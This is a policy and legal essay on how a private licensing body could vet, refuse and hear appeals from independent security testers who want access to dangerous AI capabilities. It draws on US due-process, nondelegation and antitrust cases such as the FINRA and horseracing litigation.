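The risk of error depends on the reason for refusing an applicant. A reviewer can check a certificate or company registration on paper, so a written reply from her should usually be enough. If the body suspects that she attacked a stranger's network, the answer may depend on what a client told her, and a conversation would help more than a written reply.

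The third factor includes reviewers' time and the danger of helping an attacker. Judge Richard Posner later expressed the test as an inequality. A safeguard is worth having if

C < Δp × L

C is the safeguard's cost, L is what the person would lose through a mistake, and Δp is how much the safeguard reduces the chance of a mistake. If a wrong refusal would cost the tester $10,000 and a call from a reviewer costs $200, the call is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of error by more than two percentage points. The $200 leaves out the expected damage from calls that help dishonest applicants gain access, which C must also include.

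### Five hundred refusals to stop nine attackers

Suppose 10,000 people apply, and 10 of them are malicious. Vetting that refuses 90 per cent of malicious applicants and 5 per cent of honest ones would refuse 9 malicious people and about 500 honest ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of those refused would be malicious, even though the vetting sounds accurate.

These figures are only illustrative. If 100 of the 10,000 applicants were malicious, the same vetting would stop 90 of them and wrongly refuse 495 honest people, so about 15 per cent of the refusals would be correct.

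The vetting may still be worthwhile. If each wrong refusal costs $10,000 in lost work, the 500 together cost $5 million. Stopping 9 attackers justifies that cost if they would have done more than about $556,000 of damage on average. A single attack on a hospital could do much more. But because nearly everyone refused is honest, a cheap way to correct mistakes would be valuable.

Suppose the body reviews all 509 refusals again, with the same accuracy, at $200 each. On average it would admit 475 of the honest applicants and 0.9 of the malicious ones. The honest applicants would gain $4.75 million, and the reviews would cost about $100,000. The second review would therefore be worthwhile unless the average malicious applicant would cause more than about $5 million in damage. Someone seeking help to make a pathogen could cause far more, so the body should demand stronger evidence before reversing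 a refusal for biological tools than for ordinary hacking tools.

The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes. If both look at the same blurred passport scan, the second will usually make the same mistake as the first. New evidence would prevent this, but the applicant can supply it only if she knows what was missing.

### When the evidence is secret

Sometimes the body will have a reason for refusing that it can't fully disclose, such as a warning from an intelligence agency. The US government's no-fly list, which bars suspected terrorists from aircraft, raised the same problem. In *Latif v. Holder*, thirteen American citizens and permanent residents sued after airlines refused to let them board. They had complained to the government, which replied without confirming or denying that they were on the list.

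In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon applied the *Mathews* test and ruled for the thirteen plaintiffs. The government needed only a reasonable suspicion to put someone on the No Fly List, and the file contained only the government's side, so the risk of error was high. She ordered the government to create a procedure that would tell people whether they were on the list, give them unclassified reasons and let them respond. The government then told seven of the plaintiffs that they were not on the list, four years after the case began.

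In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the revised No Fly List procedure for people still on the list, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence from them. A summary that lets the person respond to the main allegation can be enough when national security is at stake.

The Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins, is a closer comparison for AI. Before a scientist can work with these agents, the FBI checks her fingerprints and background in a security risk assessment, which must be renewed at least every three years. Federal law excludes several categories of people, including illegal drug users and anyone convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. Most of the grounds for exclusion concern facts that she can check and dispute, but one of them, suspected involvement in terrorism,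 may depend on classified information.

A refused scientist can ask for an administrative review. The government may consider secret evidence without showing it to her, and so may a court if she sues. The court can have officials remove sensitive details or write a summary for her to answer. It matters that the judge can see the evidence, because the scientist can't know what a summary leaves out.

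A licensing body for AI could often disclose the allegation without revealing its detection methods. It could tell the tester that it doubts whether a client authorized a particular test, but not describe the software that flagged the session. If the evidence is secret, it could let a security-cleared lawyer examine the file for her. Britain uses such lawyers, called special advocates, in some national security cases, but they usually can't discuss the secret material with the person they represent, so they may not learn of an innocent explanation.

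### Which rights are worth the cost?

The right to be given reasons for a refusal is the easiest to provide and probably the most useful. Reasons let an honest applicant correct a mistake and discourage reviewers from refusing people on a hunch, but they can also help a criminal work out which document to forge better. A malicious applicant with an independent 10 per cent chance of success each time would have about a 52 per cent chance of getting in within seven attempts (1 − 0.9⁷). The body could reduce this risk while still giving reasons, by linking repeated applications and requiring new evidence each time.

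Users also need to know that a restriction exists. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed course in June 2026 after a backlash over a "silent downgrade" of its Claude Fable 5 model. The company said its restrictions did not affect most coding and machine-learning work. That may be true, but a user who doesn't know a developer has limited her access has no reason to challenge the decision.

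Showing an applicant the evidence is riskier than giving her a statement of reasons, because the files may contain informants' names, unrepaired flaws in a client's systems or details of the monitoring system. The applicant should normally see documents about her own identity and qualifications. For other documents, the body could follow a practice described in *Mathews*, where claimants couldn't read their own medical reports but could choose a representative to read them.

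Human review matters most when software has rejected someone's identity document or account. The EU's data protection law already lets people ask for human intervention in many significant decisions made entirely by software. Human reviewers are slower and more expensive than software. A persuasive liar may also fool them, so they should not be able to skip the identity check.

A deadline keeps the licensing body from refusing applicants by never deciding, but it may also push reviewers into careless decisions. If the body misses a deadline, a good rule would send the case to the supervisor and let the applicant use less dangerous tools in the meantime. That would be better than granting access automatically, which criminals could exploit by flooding the office with applications, or doing nothing, which would give the body little reason to meet the deadline.

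An independent appeal would catch mistakes that a reviewer's own colleagues might overlook, and would make it harder for a developer to exclude testers who compete with it. But it takes time, and outside judges may know little about hacking. The second-review calculation suggests offering everyone a cheap written appeal, with a hearing only when the dispute depends on whom to believe. The appeal body should be able to grant access, as the SEC can, because a ruling that only criticizes the refusal would not help the tester get back to work.

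Correcting errors matters most once developers share records. U.S. law requires FINRA to have a process for disputing information in its public records. U.S. credit bureaus generally have 30 days to investigate a disputed entry, and the same limit would be reasonable here. Developers might object that offenders will dispute accurate entries, as brokers did through expungement, but the body can require evidence before changing an entry. It should not record an ordinary refusal as misconduct, since nearly all the people refused in the example had done nothing wrong.

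Compensation is the hardest right to justify. It would repay honest applicants for their losses and make the body more careful. California already allows it in some cases. The law firm Nelson Hardiman (2008) reported that medical providers there could sue certain insurers for damages if the insurers had denied them admission to a network without fair procedure. But if every wrong refusal cost $10,000, the 500 in the example would cost the body $5 million. Its reviewers might then approve doubtful applicants to avoid paying.

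Without any compensation for wrongful refusals, developers may have an incentive to refuse too many people. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the security-research project Disclose.io, found that ten state bills regulate AI developers but offer no legal safe harbour for security research done with AI. Michigan's bill lists a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model" among the critical risks that developers must plan for. A developer with such duties has a reason to refuse anyone it isn't sure about, and loses little if the refusal is a mistake. A reasonable compromise would be to refund application fees after a successful appeal and award damages only for refusals made in bad faith. FINRA similarly isn't liable for actions it takes in good faith when maintaining and sharing registration records.

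### Refusal by nationality or lack of an institution

A hearing won't help someone excluded by a general rule. If the rule bars individuals from having offensive tools, the independent tester can prove she is honest and skilled and still be refused. She needs a way to challenge the rule itself, as Pinsker had in California and as the SEC's review allows, or to ask for an exception.

China's intelligence law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and this kind of compulsion best justifies limits by country. A rule based on nationality can still allow exceptions. The Select Agent Program, for example, excludes citizens of countries that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are lawful permanent residents of the United States.

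Private companies that refuse access because of nationality may also break discrimination laws. Britain's Equality Act treats nationality as part of race and generally forbids businesses to refuse a service because of it. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, forbids businesses to discriminate by national origin, citizenship or immigration status, except where federal law requires it. A developer that follows a government order is therefore in a stronger legal position than one that draws up its own list of excluded countries.

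A licensing body should not invent its own nationality restrictions. In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a Civil Service Commission rule that kept most non-citizens out of federal jobs, holding that foreign policy was not the agency's business. President Gerald Ford then imposed much the same restriction himself, and lower courts upheld it. The case didn't concern private bodies, but its reasoning applies well to them. Elected officials should decide which countries are too risky, and the licensing body should decide whether an applicant falls under their rule.

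Lack of an institutional affiliation is a more common barrier, and recent proposals would reinforce it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes three levels of access. Anyone could use limited models, perhaps anonymously, and registered users could do research with stronger ones. Only "vetted organizations and purposes" would get models at or near the frontier, with full logging and accountability through contracts and institutions. This would make it clearer who is responsible for misuse, but independent testers would have no way to get access to the strongest models.

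Academic researchers have similar problems. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI. In eight or nine of them, the public terms did not clearly show how a researcher without an institution could put an award to her intended use. That count includes unclear cases, so some of these programmes may be more flexible than their terms suggest. Lavinda recommends that programmes track whether researchers who win access get to use it, and how long that takes. A licensing body should measure the same things for independent applicants, since a licence would be of little use if the developer's terms still required an employer.

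An independent tester with no institution behind her could offer a substitute, such as an insurer or a professional body that vouches for her. If the licensing body rejects it as inadequate, she should be able to appeal.

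## Would such a body be lawful in the United States?

Congress could probably create a private body to license users of dangerous AI capabilities if a public agency could overrule the body's harshest decisions before they took effect. Appeals courts disagree about how closely the agency must control the rest of the body's work. Developers could avoid that dispute by setting up a body themselves, without a statute, but they would risk antitrust suits whenever they agreed to turn away the same person.

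### Who has the last word?

The private nondelegation doctrine is the constitutional rule that a private body may not wield government power unless a public agency has the final say. Its leading cases concern the coal industry. In 1935 Congress let the larger coal producers and their miners agree on wages that would bind the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave some companies control over their competitors. Congress rewrote the law so that producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940).

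Courts have repeatedly upheld FINRA because the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and review its decisions afresh, according to the Sixth Circuit's ruling in *State of Oklahoma et al. v. United States et al* (2025).

The Supreme Court returned to the subject in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Phone companies pay into a fund that subsidizes service in poor and rural areas, and a private company forecasts how much the fund needs. The Court allowed this because the Federal Communications Commission appointed the company's board, approved its budget and could revise each forecast before it took effect. The Congressional Research Service (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a private body "an advisory role" while federal officials keep "decision-making authority". The ruling gives only limited support to an AI licensing body, because a reviewer who refuses a security tester judges an individual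 applicant, while the company only calculated forecasts.

### The horseracing cases

The closest test case for a new self-regulatory body is the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that Congress empowered in 2020 to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety. Owners, trainers and jockeys must register with it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it.

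At first the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the Act, even if it disagreed with the policy. When people objected to a rule about horseshoes, the FTC answered that it had no power to second-guess the Authority. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the Act down in November 2022. Congress soon gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and all three appeals courts that considered the amended rule-making powers accepted them. Thomas proposes limiting the subjects on which an AI supervisor could edit the rules. This would protect the body from political meddling, but it is risky because a court might find the same defect that the Fifth Circuit found in the original horseracing law.

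Courts still disagree about enforcement. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent three horseracing cases back to the appeals courts to reconsider after *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again that December. It reasoned that an administrative judge and then the FTC can review any penalty from scratch, and either can suspend it in the meantime. The FTC could also make rules to restrain an overzealous Authority, even requiring it to ask permission before each investigation. The court stressed that because the challengers had attacked the whole Act, they had to show that it could never be applied lawfully.

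The Fifth Circuit disagreed in June 2026 in *National Horsemen’s Benevolent & Protective Association v. Black*. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) wrote that review at the end comes too late, because by then the Authority has investigated, searched, charged and fined someone. He compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers and has the police review the fines afterwards. In one of his examples, three investigators came to a woman's home to serve notice of a doping charge. By her account, they questioned her coercively in a small room and searched her barn and her mother's car. The Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years. She settled, so the FTC never ruled on her case.

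Duncan is more persuasive about how enforcement affects people, since an investigation can ruin someone whom the agency later clears. But the Sixth Circuit's caution makes sense too, because many cases, such as that of a jockey caught on film whipping a horse too often, involve no search or subpoena. The two courts also disagree about whether the FTC can use its rule-making power to take control of enforcement. Duncan thinks an agency can't change a division of labour that Congress enacted. Congress could avoid this dispute in an AI law by writing the supervisor's control over enforcement into the statute.

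Duncan also listed powers that the SEC has over FINRA and the FTC lacks over the Authority. The SEC can investigate and sue on its own, take over enforcement of FINRA's rules, remove FINRA's board members for cause and withdraw FINRA's recognition. An AI statute that copied all of these powers would be much more likely to survive in the Fifth Circuit, though Duncan expressly declined to say whether FINRA itself is constitutional.

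In May 2026, the losing side in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court to settle the matter (*HISA Cert Petition*, 2026). The Court does not appear to have ruled by early December, and until it does, the law differs from place to place. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reports that the Act remained in effect in June, but that an injunction protected Louisiana from enforcement. An AI licensing body might likewise be lawful in Ohio but unable to enforce its rules in Texas, and a company that wanted to challenge it would choose where to sue.

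### Before an expulsion takes effect

FINRA tried to expel Alpine Securities, a brokerage, through a fast internal procedure that would have let the expulsion take effect before the SEC reviewed it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that this probably violated the private nondelegation doctrine, because a firm that has already shut down gains little from winning later. The ruling was preliminary, and it let FINRA go ahead with the hearing as long as the expulsion waited for SEC review.

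For a penalty that would end someone's business, the only safe course is to give the supervisor a chance to review it before it takes effect. The law is less clear on fines and short suspensions. The Sixth Circuit allows them if the supervisor can put the penalty on hold and review it fully, at least when the challenge is to a whole statute. The Fifth Circuit requires the supervisor to control enforcement from the investigation onwards, except perhaps when the supervisor has powers like the SEC's.

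No court appears to have decided what the private nondelegation doctrine requires when a private body refuses a first-time applicant. FINRA's refusals stand while the SEC reviews them. The reasoning in *Alpine* applies only weakly to a refused tester, who is no worse off than before she applied, but strongly to a testing firm that every developer must cut off, because the firm could lose most of its work immediately. The Cato Institute proposes that decisions to exclude a company from the AI market should either stay with a federal agency or take effect only after "prompt and independent agency review". A licensing body should follow the same rule for exclusions that every developer must enforce.

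Requiring the supervisor to review exclusions before they take effect would be dangerous if a suspected attacker could keep using a model in the meantime. Developers could remove much of this danger by suspending the user's account at once. A company that suspends a customer under its own contract is not using government power, so it needs no agency's permission. The licensing body could then seek the supervisor's approval before ordering other developers to exclude the user.

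The supervisor would not have to hear every case. The Sixth Circuit accepted an arrangement in which the FTC had an opportunity to review each penalty before it became final. The horseracing Authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings by June 2026, so a private body can decide many cases while the agency reviews the contested ones. But a supervisor that never reversed anything would invite challenges from individual refused applicants, which both appeals courts left open.

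Requiring applicants to agree in advance to the body's rules might not solve the problem either. Horseracing participants must sign such an agreement, as FINRA's members do. The Sixth Circuit left open whether the government may require one as a condition of working in an industry.

### Appointed officers and the president

The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, objects to the whole model. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA already violates the Appointments Clause. The clause requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint officers of the United States, in many cases with the Senate's consent. FINRA examines firms and enforces federal law, but its officials were not appointed that way. Morgan concludes that an AI version would be unconstitutional too.

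Duncan rejected the same argument about the horseracing Authority. He applied the test from the Supreme Court's Amtrak case, which depends on whether the government created the corporation and controls its board. The Authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before the Act passed, and the government has no role in choosing its directors. The Authority is therefore private, so the Appointments Clause doesn't apply to it.

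The challengers replied that Congress could then escape the Constitution by handing all executive power to private companies. Duncan answered that the nondelegation doctrine prevents this, since a private body must still work under an agency. That is a good answer in theory, but it makes a private body's freedom from the Appointments Clause depend on how strictly courts enforce that doctrine. In 2007 the Justice Department's legal advisers took a view closer to Morgan's, that the clause can cover private people with significant and continuing government authority. Duncan said only the Supreme Court could adopt that approach. Morgan's argument would therefore probably fail in the Fifth Circuit today, but the Supreme Court could still accept it.

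If Congress created an AI body and the government picked most of its directors, the body would probably count as part of the government, like Amtrak, and those directors would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires. Congress called the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, private, but the SEC appoints its members, and in 2010 the Supreme Court struck down the extra protection they had against dismissal. Thomas's July design, in which existing governors vote on new ones, avoids these problems better than having the supervisor choose the board.

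A private board would still have a supervisor whom the president may be able to dismiss. In March 2025 President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, although the law protected commissioners from dismissal without cause and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. The Court let her removal stand while it considered *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas assumes that the president already has this power, which is one of his reasons for preferring a private body.

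The nondelegation cases require the supervisor to have the last word over the private body. If the president controls the supervisor, the White House could press it to admit a favoured contractor or exclude testers who had embarrassed the government, even if the private board is independent. Congress can restrain the supervisor by requiring it to apply published criteria, give written reasons and defend its decisions in court. These requirements don't protect any official from being fired, so they should survive whatever the courts decide about the president's power to remove officials.

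### Why developers can't simply agree to refuse someone

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Anthropic and OpenAI can each normally decline a customer for their own reasons, but if they agree that neither will serve her, they risk a boycott claim. The New York Stock Exchange faced such a claim after it cut off Harold Silver's telephone wires. A person who wins an antitrust case can collect three times her losses.

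Legal uncertainty alone may discourage cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 but used only models they had already released. An article in Lawfare suggests they may have feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp thinks that a bare agreement among AI companies to hold back innovation would probably fail in court, because profit-seeking competitors can't be trusted to choose the right amount. He is much more hopeful about a properly run standard-setting organization. About 600 private ones operate in the United States, and courts now judge them under the "rule of reason", which weighs a restraint's actual effects on competition.

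Hovenkamp's main example is a private foundation that set standards for commercial refrigerators and rejected one manufacturer's design. The manufacturer sued and lost. The court said that a challenger had to show either that the foundation had discriminated in favour of the challenger's competitors or that its conduct as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Hovenkamp also says that members of such an organization may agree not to use products it has found unsafe.

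He was writing about products, and a licensing body would judge people. The same test could still protect the body if it published its criteria, applied them equally and gave reasons for its decisions. That protection would be weaker if the body refused anyone without an employer, because established testing firms compete with independent testers and would benefit from the rule.

Two Supreme Court cases illustrate the antitrust risk. In *Allied Tube* (1988), steel conduit makers recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit, regardless of its merits. In *Hydrolevel* (1982), an engineering society was held liable after people connected with one manufacturer used the society's name to discredit a competitor's safety device. A licensing panel that included an established testing firm could do similar harm to a tester working alone, and the licensing body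 might be liable.

A shared register is legally safer when it passes on only verified facts and each developer makes its own decision. Even so, a plaintiff could argue that the developers had quietly agreed to refuse everyone on the register. *Governing AI Without Agencies* treats antitrust as the main legal limit on private governance of AI, and recommends transparent procedures and "carefully bounded information sharing".

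### Would an exemption help?

Amodei asked in September for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety standards. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging". His suspicion is reasonable where the companies would agree on how fast to release products, since slower releases would hurt every customer. It is less persuasive against a narrow exemption for excluding proven abusers, which would harm few honest customers.

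Even if Ferguson promised not to sue, private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still bring their own cases. According to Le360 (2026), even a body that the industry set up on its own initiative would need a law to avoid accusations of collusion.

Congress can grant antitrust immunity in the statute that creates the body. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to supervise them and was using it. Courts are reluctant to infer such immunity, so an AI law should state it expressly and limit it to decisions that the supervisor can review. That would answer part of Ferguson's objection, because the companies would get immunity only where a public agency could stop them from abusing it.

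The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures limited antitrust protection. It requires courts to judge them under the rule of reason, and limits damages to the plaintiff's actual losses if the venture has notified the government. In April 2026 the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, asked antitrust agencies to presume that AI ventures limited to research, testing and validation help competition. Developers could use such protection to build shared tests for vetting customers, but it would be a poor fit for an agreement to refuse named customers.

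Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president's delegates sponsor "voluntary agreements" among companies to meet a threat to national defence. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits. The Attorney General must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

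An agreement on excluding dangerous hackers might qualify, but it would need approval from an administration that has resisted guardrails on AI, after advice from a sceptical FTC. It would bind only the companies that signed it, and the Act gives testers who are refused access no right to a hearing. The agreement could serve as a stopgap for a narrow rule, such as closing the accounts of users whom the government and at least one developer had confirmed as attackers, but it would be a weak basis for deciding thousands of ordinary applications.

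### What needs Congress

| Step | Without Congress? | Main legal problem |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer vets its own users | Yes, as now | Contract and discrimination law |
| Developers adopt a common vetting standard | Yes, through an open process | Rules that favour incumbents |
| An independent office checks identity and credentials for all of them | Yes, if each developer still decides | Unfair refusals by the office |
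| Developers share verified reports of abuse | Probably | A hidden boycott; defamation |
| All developers agree to exclude the same users | Risky without a Defense Production Act agreement | Boycott claims |
| Every developer must join and obey | No | Only a law can compel them |
| Using a model without a licence becomes a federal offence | No | Only Congress can create the offence |

The government can also act on its own by making good vetting a condition of its contracts, and the Commerce Department can restrict foreign users under export-control law, as it did in June. A state could set up its own licensing body if it supervised the body as actively as the North Carolina dental ruling requires, though Congress might later override the state's scheme. None of these measures would give a tester who was refused access an appeal that could force every developer to reconsider.

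Such a body would face some of the same difficulties in Europe and Britain. The European Union's courts have limited the transfer of discretionary public powers to private bodies since the *Meroni* case in 1958. EU competition law also forbids collective boycotts. The EU's highest court ruled in the *Superleague* case (2023) that football's governing bodies need transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria if they are to have the power to approve new competitions. Britain has no equivalent of the private nondelegation doctrine, because Parliament can give statutory powers to a private body. British competition law would still apply to a purely voluntary scheme. British courts can also review a private body that performs a public function, as they decided in a 1987 case about the panel that polices company takeovers. A tester who was refused access might therefore have a route to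 court that she would lack in the United States.

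## How would a body that licenses AI users have to be built?

FINRA and NERC mostly govern their own members. A brokerage firm that dislikes a proposed FINRA rule can comment on it and vote for governors who share its view. An AI licensing body would have developers as members but would spend most of its time judging their customers, who would have no vote.

FINRA's individual brokers have no vote either. But each works for a firm that does, and the firm wants its broker licensed because he earns it money. A developer has less reason to stand up for an independent security tester. If the body refuses her a license, the developer loses one small subscription and avoids a small risk.

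The body could refuse an honest tester, who would lose the work, or admit a criminal, who might take down a hospital's network. Its members would rarely bear the harm from either mistake. Developers have some reason to want strict screening to prevent catastrophes, but little reason to worry about wrongful refusals. A body that answered only to developers would probably turn away too many people who work alone and be more lenient with large customers.

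The supervisor and the courts could correct some of this, but they mostly see cases that someone brings to them. The body therefore also needs outsiders on its board and must publish enough about its decisions for others to spot a pattern.

### Company, industry body or state?

Developers could go on vetting separately, a supervised industry body could take over, or the government could issue licences itself.

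| | Each company | Supervised industry body | State licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Knows the model and holds the usage logs | Can borrow developers' staff, but needs the government for intelligence | Has criminal records and intelligence, but struggles to hire AI engineers |
| Speed | Days for basic access, weeks for more | Probably similar, plus time for appeals | Probably the slowest |
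| Consistency | Poor, since each developer has its own rules | One standard | One standard |
| Independence | None, because applicants are customers | Depends on the board and the supervisor | Independent of developers, but not of the president |
| Exposure to capture | The interested party makes the decision | High without strong outside members | Lower from developers, higher from politicians |

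Companies know less than the government about who is attacking whom. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that developers design their access programmes without the government's classified intelligence. Federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure also appear less involved in those programmes. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt want the government to negotiate access for these groups alongside the companies' own programmes, but they do not propose a state licence for everyone.

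Four Comcast employees, writing for Aspen Digital, think published rules would be enough, without a new licensing regime. The rules would cover who is eligible, what participants owe in return, who gets access first, who coordinates and who enforces. At present, they argue, an organization that a developer leaves out has to guess whether the reason was "risk, relevance, or relationships", while the chosen firms gain an edge over their competitors. They base their proposal on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a flaw privately and give its maker time to fix it.

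That custom spread without a licensing body. But a researcher who has found a flaw can publish it if the maker ignores her, whereas a refused applicant has no such leverage. The Comcast group would also base eligibility largely on how much damage an organization's failure would do, which a large telecoms company can show more easily than a lone tester.

The case for a state licence is stronger in biology than in hacking. Few people need a model's help with dangerous pathogens, some of the evidence against applicants will be secret, and the FBI already checks scientists who handle such pathogens. Thousands of people could apply for hacking tools, and mistakes are usually easier to repair, so a supervised industry body seems better for hacking.

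Neither kind of body exists yet. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that companies that had signed the White House accord agreed on 3 December to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Those auditors will monitor the safety of models, not the vetting of users. Australia announced a regulator for frontier AI in November, but the duties listed in Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) also fall on companies.

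### Who sits on the board?

Thomas would have a mostly independent committee nominate governors. Each nominee would need approval from both the industry governors and the independent majority. The supervisor could veto a candidate but not choose one. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

This would make it hard for a president to pack the board, but it would also give developers a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. A candidate known for criticizing the ban on individual testers might never be appointed.

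Seats for users would weaken that veto. A tester probably couldn't take an independent seat, because FINRA's definition excludes anyone with a material business relationship with a member, and testers buy their tools from members. Users would therefore need their own category. A board of 20 might have 11 independent governors, six from developers and three elected by licensed users. If only the developers' six governors voted on candidates, three of them could block one. If the users' governors voted too, blocking a candidate would take five of the nine.

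Only existing licence holders could elect the users' governors, and they may prefer to have fewer competitors, as North Carolina's dentists did. Some of the independent seats should therefore go to people who can represent refused applicants and likely victims such as hospitals. No governor should decide individual applications. Thomas thinks governors should resemble activist investors more than eminent academics. Experience of running a tribunal or a bank's fraud department would probably be more useful to a licensing body than either background.

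### Who pays, and what if the body stalls?

The statute would set upper and lower limits on Thomas's levy on computing providers, as a percentage of spending on computing, so that nobody could underfund the body or let it grow unchecked. The levy would also cover foreign and open-weight models that run on American infrastructure. But it would not entirely remove developers' influence, since Google both builds models and sells computing power.

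The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry-funded evaluators to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. It recommends that only non-industry money pay for writing safety standards and that industry money go into shared testing tools.

That split would be easier to afford for vetting people than for testing models. If 10,000 people apply each year and each file takes three hours to review, the work comes to 30,000 hours, or about 19 full-time reviewers. At $150,000 each, they would cost less than $3 million a year. Monitoring users after approval would cost much more, and the levy could pay for that.

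The body could also charge applicants a flat fee, which would bring in the same amount whether or not it admitted them. An annual charge on licence holders would reward the body for every person it admitted. The application fee should be small, because testers who work alone would pay it themselves.

Even a well-funded body may fail to act. Thomas expects that an SRO under no pressure would write one set of rules that satisfied its statute and then stop. He would let the supervisor set a deadline for a rule on a specific subject, and write the rule itself if the SRO's response was inadequate. In access licensing, the rule most likely to stall is one that lets people without an employer get a license, since neither developers nor established testing firms need it.

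A supervisor could also use this power for political ends. Thomas's safeguards are public comment, written reasons and court review, but these would delay good rules as well as bad ones. Congress could avoid the most predictable dispute by putting the route for individuals in the statute.

### A licence that moves with the tester

Thomas proposes a licence that developers' safety officers could take from one employer to the next. A tester's licence could work the same way and spare her from proving her identity and skill to every developer.

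Congress would have to decide whether developers must honour the body's licences. If they must, a developer might have to serve someone it distrusts and then face a lawsuit over what that person does. If they needn't, a licence might be of little use. A compromise would let a developer refuse a licensed user only for a security reason, which it would have to file with the body. The body could order access if it found the reason unjustified, much as the SEC can when FINRA denies someone access. A licence that opens several developers' tools is also more valuable to a thief, so its holder should need a physical security key to use it.

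### What should the register and the statistics show?

A register of refusals would stop criminals from trying one developer after another. Suppose each of twelve developers independently stops 90 per cent of malicious applicants. A criminal who applied to all twelve would be accepted by at least one about 72 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9¹²). With a single, equally accurate office and no second attempt, his chance would be 10 per cent.

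Only the body's own reviewers would need to see refusals. Each entry could show them that someone had applied before and what evidence was missing, and it could expire after a year. A developer's query would show only whether a person held a valid licence or was under a shared exclusion. Queries are also safer than sending every developer a copy of the list. The Council on Foreign Relations article warns that a body with early access to every laboratory's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies, and a list of people with hacking tools would attract them too.

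Each quarter, the body should publish its waiting times and its numbers of applications, refusals, successful appeals and proven abuses, with separate figures for individuals, small firms and large firms. Criminals could use these figures to see which group gets licenses most easily, and figures for a very small group could identify a person, so the body could delay publication and merge small groups.

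Individuals might be refused more often than companies only because their evidence is weaker. The supervisor could check by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in whether the applicant is a person or a company.

### Applicants from abroad

Companies and governments around the world run the same software, so a tester in Seoul who finds a flaw may help protect a hospital in Ohio. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allied governments will probably be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as a judge of international standards. They would probably be more reluctant if it refused to license their citizens.

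Reviewers can't easily check a criminal record in another country, even if elected officials have allowed applicants from there. Countries could eventually recognize each other's licences for users, as Google hopes they will for models. But few governments have an office that could vouch for a tester, so at first the body would have to rely on police certificates and on professional credentials such as CREST's.

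Foreign testers could vote for the users' governors on the same terms as Americans, since choosing a governor doesn't require the security clearance that Thomas cites as a reason to deny foreign developers a vote.

### From application to appeal

In the finished system, the independent tester applies once, to the licensing body. She shows her passport, registers a security key and agrees to a criminal record check. To prove her skill, she sends a certificate or evidence that she has found a serious flaw. She has no employer, so an insurer or a professional association vouches for her.

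Within two days, an applicant can use defensive tools at every developer. Access to offensive tools takes up to two weeks. Once she has it, she must file a signed authorization from the client for each job, listing the systems and dates, and the licensing body telephones a random sample of clients. The developer runs the model, keeps the logs and can pause her session if something looks wrong. If she breaks a rule, the response starts with a query and can rise to exclusion by every developer.

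Suppose the body refuses a security tester access to offensive tools because it couldn't reach one of her clients, and tells her so in a letter. She sends the contract and a new telephone number, and a different reviewer has two weeks to reconsider. If he also refuses, she can appeal in writing to a panel that includes nobody from a developer or a competing testing firm. The panel has 30 days to decide and can order access. After that, she can appeal to the supervisor and then to a federal court.

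This could take about two months even before she reaches the supervisor, and her client would probably have hired someone else. The body could reduce the harm by letting her keep the defensive tools and use the offensive ones under an accredited firm's supervision while she waits. She would still be better off than now, when neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets an individual apply for its offensive tier. A beginner with no clients and no published work would still fail and have to start at a firm, as a new broker does.

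### Would established companies use it to exclude rivals?

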